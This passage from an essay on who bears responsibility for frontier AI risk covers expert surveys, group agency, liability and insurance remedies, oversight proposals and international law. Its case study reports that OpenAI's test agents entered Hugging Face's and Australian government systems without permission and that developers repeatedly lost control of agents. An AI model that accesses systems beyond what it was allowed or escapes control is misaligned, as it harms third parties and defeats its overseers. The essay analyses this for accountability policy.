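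Safety-minded companies may also make the whole industry look respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira argues that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, a YouTuber debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Neither man could measure how much Anthropic's example encourages others.

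By November the criticism had spread well beyond former employees. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reported. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei said should slow down.

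The race to the top has produced some safety measures, and Anthropic may well be more careful than a company that would have taken its place. But the defence holds only if Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety outweighs its influence on their speed, and nobody has shown that it does. The people best placed to judge this have careers, friendships and in some cases billions of dollars that depend on the answer.

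### What 272 experts thought

Many of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were from outside the companies and so had less at stake. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds of the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The table gives the usual range of median scores, out of 5, for five of the seven kinds of actor they rated.

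| Actor | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | – |
| Users of AI | 3 at most | 4–5 |
| Other people affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | Comparatively low | 2 |

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median, though the paper's supplement puts the second figure at 50%. For most risks, the experts reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible. They agreed less about actors with moderate responsibility. The researchers think more data would not settle this, because the experts disagreed about values, such as how much to blame someone who contributes only indirectly.

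One expert thought governments had even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. Another, writing about discrimination by AI, compared developers to knife makers, who would sell only blunt knives if we blamed them for stabbings. The comparison applies when a user asks a chatbot to write something hateful, but not when a model escapes during a company's own tests, before it has any users.

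The survey is good evidence that AI risk specialists mostly agree about who should act, but weaker evidence that they are right. Of the 227 experts who stated where they worked, only 9 were at frontier AI companies and 12 were in government, so the panel mostly assigned responsibility to other people.

Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody is responsible because everybody is supposed to be. The two main actors they identify, developers and the government, could also fail together. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, and developers under pressure may lobby the government for weaker rules.

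### Weighing the people involved

The survey had no separate categories for executives, directors, shareholders, employees or voters. One way to compare their responsibility is by what they know, what they could stop, what they gain and what they would lose by refusing. Somebody who knows a great deal, could easily stop the research and profits from it has the least excuse for letting it continue.

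| Party | Knowledge of the danger | Power to stop research | What they gain from it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | High | High within their company | Wealth, fame and influence | Much of that wealth, and perhaps their job |
| Directors | Mostly what executives tell them | High, if a majority agrees and the staff accept it | Fees, shares and status | A seat on the board |
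| Large shareholders | Varies, and is high for business partners | High if they control the votes, otherwise mostly the power to withhold money | Large profits | Some of those profits |
| Small savers in index funds | Low | Almost none | Slightly larger pensions | Some time, and perhaps higher fees |
| Staff | High about their own work | Low alone, high together | High pay and shares | Unvested shares, a career and, for some, a visa |
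| Officials | Lower than the companies' | High, and can cover every company in a country | Growth, donations and political credit | Their office or their party's support |
| Voters | Low | Tiny alone, high together | Useful products and a richer country | Very little |

Founders who control their companies have the weakest excuse. They would lose the most money by refusing, but they can best afford the loss. An Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion could lose nine-tenths of it and still have $2 billion. Alphabet's founders and Zuckerberg also have enough votes to choose the directors, so they cannot blame the board. Their best defence is that their rivals would carry on, but that gives them a duty to seek an agreement with those rivals and to keep it.

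A director has less information but can demand more. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips and money that it would struggle to replace, so they are far more responsible than their lack of ordinary votes suggests.

Among staff, a senior researcher who decides how to train a model is more responsible than an accountant at the same company. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A company can replace one researcher but could not easily replace hundreds who left together. OpenAI's employees used that power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, and they could use it to demand a slower pace. An employee who waits for others to organise such a demand has some responsibility when nobody does.

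People can also refuse without resigning. The week Coxon left, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. Pachocki could do more to slow OpenAI from inside than Coxon could from outside, so he bears more responsibility if it does not slow down.

Small savers can change almost nothing by voting or selling their shares. A saver might reasonably ask her pension fund to vote for more caution, but it would be absurd to blame her as much as a director.

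A single voter is very unlikely to decide an election, but Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Suppose a voter in a close election has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the result, and one candidate's policies would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Those policies would prevent 8 million expected deaths worldwide, so a vote for that candidate would save 0.8 of a life in expectation. This is a good reason to vote carefully, provided the voter can tell which candidate would reduce the risk. The winner is still more responsible than the voter, because the winner will know more and can act directly.

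Officials can best address the problem of competition, because they can slow every company in their country at once. They know less than the companies do, but they can hire experts and demand information. A senator who votes for a strict law that fails has done much of what he could, and has a much better excuse than a president who opposed it to please donors.

### Blaming a company or a state

People often say that OpenAI or the United States is responsible, without naming a person. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this can be literally true. A group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

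Their argument depends partly on the way a group's decision can differ from its members' opinions. Suppose a company trains a model only if the model is safe enough, the security is good enough and the business needs it. Three directors answer as follows:

| | Safe enough? | Secure enough? | Needed? | Train the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
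| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the board votes on each question separately, the company trains the model even though every director thinks it should not. The same could happen in a company where different committees approve safety, security and spending. Each director could truthfully say that she opposed the project. The company still made the choice, and it could have used a better procedure.

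The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do, because only people can form intentions and carry them out. He also worried that blaming a company would let the guilty people inside it escape. This can happen in practice. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a criminal case against the company and some of its managers collapsed.

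List and Pettit reply that blaming the group need not reduce anybody's own blame. In the example of the three directors, whoever designed the voting procedure may be at fault for using one that could approve a project nobody wanted. Director A is at fault if she saw the result and said nothing. The engineers who carried out the decision are also responsible for their part if they knew the model was unsafe.

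A state can be responsible in the same way. It has procedures for making decisions and can keep a promise after its leaders have changed, which is why a new government still owes the old one's debts. An American who voted against a reckless policy may have to help pay for the damage through her taxes, but she does not deserve blame for it. Chinese citizens are even less responsible, because they cannot vote their leaders out.

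The AI industry as a whole is different, because it has no procedure for making decisions. Saying that "the industry" raced blames nobody in particular. But the philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be at fault for failing to organise. If several passengers on a train could together stop an attacker, and it is obvious what they should do, they cannot excuse themselves by saying they were not a group. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would favour a pause that every competitor joined. Neither could impose one, but each can be blamed if he did not seriously try to arrange it.

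## Making decision-makers answer before and after harm

If Hassabis and Amodei never seriously try to arrange a pause, they may deserve blame, but nobody could sue them for it. Courts mostly influence companies by making them pay for the harm they do, and a company that expects to pay has a financial reason to prevent accidents.

### Why lawsuits deter too little

That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. The company in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company could expect to pay only $10 billion of it.

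Suppose the company could halve the danger by spending $12 billion on safety. The public would be $250 billion better off, but the company would save only $5 billion in expected payments, so it would lose money by being careful. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster less severe, because it would go bankrupt even if a safeguard limited the damage to $25 trillion.

Victims of smaller accidents can also struggle to win compensation, because they usually have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses, and the company holds most of the evidence. Courts rarely award damages to people who faced a danger but suffered no harm. The farmer in Chad cannot collect anything for a 1% chance of dying, and no court would exist to hear the case after an extinction.

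Developers can also use contracts to shift the cost of harm to their customers. One large AI provider makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Those customers may have far less money than the developer, and they have no say in how it trains its models. But such a contract does not bind outsiders, who can still try to sue the developer.

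### Ways to make somebody pay more

The table shows how several remedies would change the example. The last column shows how much the company or its owners would save by halving the danger. The safety work pays for itself only if that saving exceeds its $12 billion cost.

| Remedy | Most that victims could collect | Expected payment | Saving from halving the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
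| The company must also insure $2 trillion of damage | $3 trillion | $30 billion | $15 billion, if its premium falls with the danger |
| Four rivals, each worth $1 trillion, pay what the company cannot | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Shareholders can lose twice the value of their shares | $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Shareholders must pay for all the damage | $50 trillion, if they have it | $500 billion | $250 billion |

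Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk it creates before any harm occurs. An insurer that covered $2 trillion of damage would charge at least $20 billion, and could charge $10 billion less if the company halved the risk.

However, insurance can make a company more careless because somebody else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect the company's work, refuse coverage unless the company follows safety rules, and make it pay part of each claim. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety checks as a formality and hide information.

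Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Companies already have a reason to keep their customers safe, because customers who feel unsafe can go elsewhere, but outsiders have no such influence. He would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer with no competitors to undercut, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. He would also stop a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, since that would amount to insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though his employer did not fund the research.

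The main objection is that nobody knows what premium to charge. Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, but there has never been an AI catastrophe. If the insurer estimated the risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the company would pay a tenth of the right premium and might seem safer than it was. Insurers also could not cover the worst cases. Worldwide, they collect less than $10 trillion a year in premiums for all kinds of insurance combined, so even $2 trillion of cover for one company is optimistic.

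Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that when a frontier AI company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use their compute and AI revenue. Each company would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them.

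The US nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement. Each power station carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so victims would bear any further losses unless Congress acted.

As the table shows, shared liability raises the expected payment to $50 billion, but the company that creates the danger still saves only $5 billion by halving it. Its rivals bear $40 billion of the expected payment, and they would have to persuade the company to be careful without being able to inspect its secret research or give it orders. A careful company might reasonably resent paying for a reckless one. It might also become less careful itself, because if a rival's $50 trillion disaster would bankrupt it anyway,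 it has less to lose by causing one. Tan's racers ignore the cost of ruin for a similar reason.

Shareholder liability would make the people who profit from a risk help pay for the harm it causes. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should owe any damages the company leaves unpaid, each in proportion to her holding. Share prices would then reflect much more of the danger, and companies would find it harder to raise money for risky projects.

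But a saver with $10,000 of shares in the company would owe $490,000, although she had almost no power to prevent the disaster. Rich owners could avoid this liability by selling their shares to people or shell companies with no assets to lose. Shareholders in many American banks faced a milder version until the 1930s, under which they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares.

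A fairer rule might apply only to owners who can influence the company's decisions, such as controlling founders and the large business partners that supply its money and chips. It would raise less money than a rule for all owners, but it would put at risk the other wealth of the founders, who have the most power to slow the research.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the fact that courts cannot collect damages for the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that they should charge extra for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The extra charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's own losses. A simple version of the calculation is:

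punitive damages = expected harm that victims could never collect / chance of a near miss

In the example, victims could never collect $49 trillion of the damage, which is $490 billion in expectation. If the company had a 70% chance of a near miss, the court would add $700 billion in punitive damages after one happened. If the chance were only 10%, the court would have to add $4.9 trillion, which the company could not pay. The remedy therefore works best when near misses are common or catastrophes are very unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% and the chance of a near miss 10%, the punitive damages would be $49 billion, which a company of this size could pay.

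To set the amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. LeCun and Yudkowsky would give very different estimates. American courts would also need to change the law, because they usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's losses. A near miss that cost its victim $10 million would therefore rarely lead to more than about $90 million in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case.

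Very large penalties would also tempt companies to hide their near misses. That could leave the public less safe, because near misses are among its best warnings. Weil's remedy would need to require companies to report them, with a heavier penalty for concealment.

### What the proposed laws would change

Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could no longer escape liability by saying that it had not told the model to do what it did.

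Under the clause, a developer worth $1 trillion would still pay at most $1 trillion, however much damage a catastrophe caused, as in the first row of the table. Much also depends on the wording, such as whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay. The sponsors published only an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

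Two other American proposals would shift more liability to AI developers. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, covers hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

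Murphy says that the heads of AI companies could go to prison. That threat would still deter an executive whose company could not pay for the damage. Without the words "had reason to know," an executive could protect himself by not asking for tests. But a prosecutor would still have to show who was at fault, which is difficult when hundreds of people worked on the system.

The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have led to calls for a new one. Part of the debate is about who should pay when a model causes harm during testing, before anyone has bought it.

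### Who can say no

Even a company that could pay for all the damage it caused would pay only after the harm was done. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who can prevent the harm and who must answer for letting it happen. It says people have control only if some of them can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. A shutdown switch is therefore useful only if it works and somebody has the authority to use it.

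Their paper, published in October, asks every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer would contain a person's name, a date, a number others can check, and a power to stop the work, which someone has used or tested. If nobody has used or tested that power, the organisation should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in how many decisions changed after a challenge than in how many projects were stopped. Frequent stops might mean that the supervisor was alert or that the company kept starting dangerous projects.

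### A name on each decision

The paper first proposes that one named person be responsible for each important decision, and that the company record the decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named anyone who overrode a serious warning, but objectors' names would stay confidential.

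This would help in the earlier example of a tester whose manager left her warning out of a summary. The tester's objection would be in the record, so the directors would have a chance to see it before approving the model. This would also help when three directors, deciding question by question, approve a project that none of them supports as a whole. One of them would have to sign the entire decision, and all three would refuse.

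Someone may give an AI agent a task and then move to another job while the agent keeps working. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give each agent a named owner, a written purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

The person named as responsible for a decision could become a scapegoat. A company might name a safety officer who has no real power to refuse, then dismiss her after an accident and change nothing else. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the decision's owner to have defined authority and enough seniority to be meaningfully accountable. At Meta, almost anyone except Zuckerberg would be a poor choice for the largest decisions, because he could replace the directors who backed that person.

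Too much personal blame can also distort decisions. Surgeons who fear for their published death rates may refuse to operate on the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether the decision's owner looked at the evidence and answered the objections, not whether the decision turned out well. A complicated failure may have no single cause, so naming one owner should not excuse everyone else.

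A record can also have no effect. The company might write down an objection after it has already decided, or publish a long explanation that nobody has the power to act on. An owner is accountable only if a review can lead to a correction, compensation or a penalty. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter for AI companies, for example, would have executives sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

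### A supervisor and two clocks

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want these evaluators to become supervisors with the power to stop some actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model, or letting agents work outside a secure test environment. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none directly paid its own supervisor. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive.

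This power could begin with a contract, but a company might withdraw just when the supervisor wanted to stop something valuable. Signing would also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals had no supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power should take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed, and that a law should eventually replace the contract.

Supervisors can also fail to use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and taken many measures, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor might hesitate longer, because stopping a training run by mistake would cost the company a great deal and the supervisor might never be able to prove it had prevented harm.

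Finally, companies would publish how long they took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company produces a new model every four months, but one team needs six months to review each. The team would finish reviewing the first model six months after it was ready, but the fourth a year after it was ready, by which time the company would have built three more.

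Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". Each company would state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step. They do not claim that a model is safe if its review takes less time than its training, since the speed of a review does not show how good it is. Companies would have an incentive to start timing the building late or make the checks easy, so the supervisor would time both the building and the review.

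A company could publish its records, its two times and its rule for taking the next step without asking permission or slowing down. That makes the proposal easier to adopt than a pause, but it also means the first stage might not reduce the danger much. The four authors support the proposal with 50 older practices, from juries to aircraft flight recorders, and acknowledge that these do not prove it would work for AI. Three of them develop tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if companies adopted it.

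### How OpenAI answered for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had entered Hugging Face's systems without permission during an internal test. The incident was small compared with the disasters that worry people most, so it shows how well existing ways of holding a company to account work when people survive to use them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for its full records and challenged it to provide $100 million of computing power to strengthen the defences of his platform's users. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a report on 26 August and promised stricter controls. The committee belongs to the OpenAI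 Foundation, so OpenAI was still largely judging itself.

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*).

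California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after demanding evidence from the company in September. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would break the state's law on unfair competition. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

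OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the state learned far more by investigating than the public learned from OpenAI's statements. Even then, Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

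OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). There is some support for his claim that other companies have the same problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and eventually found four cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. But if the problem is common, that is a reason to investigate other companies too, not to excuse OpenAI.

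The possible fines are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state can ask for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, one for each loss of control, OpenAI's two organisations would owe $400,000 between them, which would not deter a company of that size. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either fine. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

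OpenAI's answers were incomplete by the standards of *Who Can Say No?* because the company explained what had happened but did not name the person who approved the tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the company and 100 unidentified "Does" as defendants, but no executive. The "Does" are placeholders that let the state add people later. Suing the Foundation makes sense because it can replace the company's directors.

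Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop the tests beforehand, and the company's own checks were too slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers noticed some unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. California sued almost four months after the disclosure, which is quick for a court case but very slow for an industry in which companies release new models every few weeks.

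Dozens of public interest groups blamed the incident on both OpenAI's choices and the lack of enforceable standards for such tests, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Both explanations can be true, since OpenAI decided how to run the tests and Congress had left that decision to the company.

### What states owe one another

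OpenAI's models also gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint. If that is true, Australia could complain to OpenAI. It is harder to say whether Australia could hold the United States responsible.

Under rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do and for people who act on its instructions or under its control, but not normally for a private company. If the US government ran a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would therefore be directly responsible for the harm the project caused abroad. A country harmed by OpenAI instead, such as Australia, would have to show that the US government had breached a duty of its own.

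States have a duty to take steps to keep private parties in their territory from harming other states. Fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s, and an international tribunal made Canada pay although a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal's final decision, in 1941, also limited the smelter's future emissions. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the same court said that a state can be responsible if it does not take the necessary steps to regulate private polluters.

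This is a duty to make a serious effort to prevent harm, which lawyers call due diligence, so a government that required independent checks and acted on warnings could meet it even if a model later escaped. A government would have a much weaker defence if it knew about repeated losses of control and did nothing, and after the events of 2026 American officials can no longer say that they had no warning.

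Another set of rules from 2001 deals with dangerous activities before they do harm. Under them, a state should require permission for such activities, assess the danger to other countries, and warn and consult those countries. The rules cover even a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from AI. But they never became a treaty, and they apply only to activities that do harm through their physical consequences. An AI system that helped somebody release a biological virus might be covered, but one that only stole data probably would not.

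Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 treaty, a country must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every precaution and a private company launched them. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar treaty for AI would give governments a financial reason to supervise their AI companies. The countries with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose by signing it.

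Without such a treaty, an injured country would struggle to get a ruling. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The United Nations General Assembly could ask the court for an opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, but the opinion would not be binding. Countries can also put pressure on each other without a court. Chad could withhold little that would affect the United States, but the Netherlands could refuse to let ASML export its chipmaking machines.
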